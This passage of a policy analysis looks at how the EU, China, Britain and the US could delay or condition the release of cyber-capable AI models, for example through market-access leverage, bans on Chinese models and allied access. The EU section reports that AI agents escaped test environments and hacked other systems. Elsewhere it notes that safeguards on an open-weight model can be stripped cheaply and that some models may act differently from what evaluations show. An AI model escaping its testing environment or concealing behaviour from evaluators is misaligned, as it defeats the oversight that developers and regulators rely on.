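The pipeline argument is strong for flaws in open-source code, which anyone can copy and search for as long as they like, but weaker for closed systems and long attacks. A release rule would probably do least to protect the open-source code that hospital suppliers use, because attackers can keep working on it with whatever model they have.

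### What Europe can do

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over models made elsewhere. Its AI Act applies to developers that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they are capable enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

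However, the Act doesn't impose a release condition. Heron's developer would have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but it could launch without the Commission's approval and without waiting for hospitals. Other EU laws require hospitals, banks and water companies to manage their cyber risks, but those duties aren't tied to any model's release date.

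The Commission may soon use its new powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* reported that some lawyers think the law exempts such tests as research.

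Both sides can find support in the Act. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that breaks into a real company's network is plainly acting in the real world. The developers can reply that they meant to run simulations, and that the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory. The defence would be weaker for a model already on sale in Europe. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could restrict sales of Heron but might have no power over dangerous experiments with it beforehand.

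### What China and Britain can do

Unlike the United States and the EU, China already has a compulsory check before launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a developer must complete a security assessment and register with regulators before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly concerns what a chatbot says, so a model could pass and still be excellent at hacking. Under the technical standard, assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

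The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public. On a plain reading, a company that only uploads weights to a foreign website doesn't need to register. But most large Chinese developers also run services at home, so officials have many ways to pressure them.

Beijing could therefore do more than Washington to keep Chinese models from attackers elsewhere, if it wanted to. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their best models. In November the House committees also mentioned reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access. Neither Zafar nor the committees say that China has done so, and Z.ai went ahead with GLM-5.3 after those meetings. China's reasons may also have little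 to do with protecting foreign hospitals. If it restricted exports to protect its own advantage, it could still let its intelligence services use the models.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill.

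The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement, because both the United States and China belong to it. But nothing in the announced themes would delay a release, and principles alone wouldn't have stopped Z.ai from publishing its weights. Independent checks would be the most useful part for a release rule. If American and Chinese developers accepted the same cyber tests before release, each government would at least know how much time its defenders had.

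### Market access as leverage

A government can influence a foreign developer by threatening to close its market, and the threat works better the more the developer earns there. Anthropic and OpenAI have many paying customers in Europe and would probably make large concessions to keep them. The threat is weaker against a company that gives its model weights away, because it has less revenue to lose.

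It also gives customers an alternative to American services. In April testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) said that cheap Chinese open models undercut American AI services and reduce the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. Even major American companies use these models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to an American AI company. In *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, Kitson (2026) relays a similar worry about the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. A long waiting period would probably give foreign customers another reason to choose a supplier that Washington can't cut off.

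American leverage over Chinese developers can be weak. Z.ai trained and published GLM-5.3 even though the Commerce Department had already put the company on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell it. That leverage could increase as Chinese developers look for revenue. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that depends on fees from Western companies could lose that income if their governments object to its next release.

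A developer can also formally withdraw from a market while people there can still download its model's weights. In 2024, Meta's licence for some of its Llama 3.2 models excluded people and companies based in the EU. Law-abiding companies take such a clause seriously, but a ransomware gang can use the weights without a licence. According to the House committees, the gang could also remove GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing.

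### What would a ban on Chinese models close?

The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models outright. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a mix of technical defences against copying, limits on government purchases, and support for American competitors. The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November the administration was considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, publicly disclose their use of Chinese models.

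Members of Congress have proposed going further, in bills that include the China FIREWALL Act. Another bill, described by PYMNTS, would bar federal agencies from using listed models from adversary countries without an exemption. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes a much broader bill that would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there.

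The China FIREWALL Act, like any American law, could bind only people and companies within reach of American courts. If it kept Chinese models out of American businesses, it could reduce the risk of hidden weaknesses in those models and deny their developers some income. If it also stopped American cloud companies from hosting them, small-time criminals would lose a convenient way to run models too large for their own computers. These benefits have little to do with Heron's patch window, because a gang abroad could still download GLM-5.3, run it on foreign servers and attack a hospital in Texas.

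A careless ban would also hurt that hospital's defenders, who may want to test their systems with the model that attackers are likely to use, so any version of the law should exempt security testing.

Measures against copying might do more to protect a patch window, because they could lengthen foreign models' lag. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft bill from Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga that would have officials identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly extract results from American models and consider sanctions against them. The benefit depends on how much these companies rely on copying, and Z.ai's experience on the Entity List suggests that sanctions alone may not deter them.

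Booz Allen recommends a "binding readiness clock" for critical infrastructure, which would set a deadline for utilities without restricting when models are released, so it wouldn't depend on controlling foreign developers. The deadline would be worth having even if every release rule failed, because an installed patch blocks attacks on the flaw it fixes whether the attacker uses Heron or GLM-5.3.

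### Allies without early access

An American rule would be easier to get around if allies refused to support it. They have little reason to support a rule that keeps them from the most powerful models, as the administration was keeping them in July.

Allies still benefit when American partners repair software that everyone uses, because a hospital in Seoul gets the same Windows update as one in Chicago. But much important software is local. South Korean banks have long required customers to install security programs made by Korean companies, and in 2025 Korean researchers reported 19 flaws in seven of them. If no Korean organisation gets Heron early, probably nobody will use it to search those programs before attackers can.

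The excluded defenders may turn to Chinese models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access of Mythos, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. The argument suits Z.ai's business, but Commey's model partly supports it. Under the model's baseline numbers, about half of ordinary defenders would still lack an equivalent after a year of restriction, compared with 39 percent of sophisticated attackers, so a release would benefit the defenders more. But it would also give small-time criminals nearly the whole capability at once.

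Defenders who rely on a Chinese model take another risk. The House committees warn that these models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. An American policy that pushed Korean banks toward a model the US government distrusts would expose an ally to that risk.

Allies also help measure the lag that any patch window depends on. UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on Kimi K3 a week after the model came out, before its weights were due to be released, and Japan's institute has tested GLM-5.3. The United States would struggle to do all this alone because CAISI's budget is small.

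Adding partners raises the risk of a leak, so officials could start with allied security institutes and the companies that maintain important local software. In return, allied governments could agree to hold Heron back until the same date, which would stop its developer from launching early in Tokyo or London.
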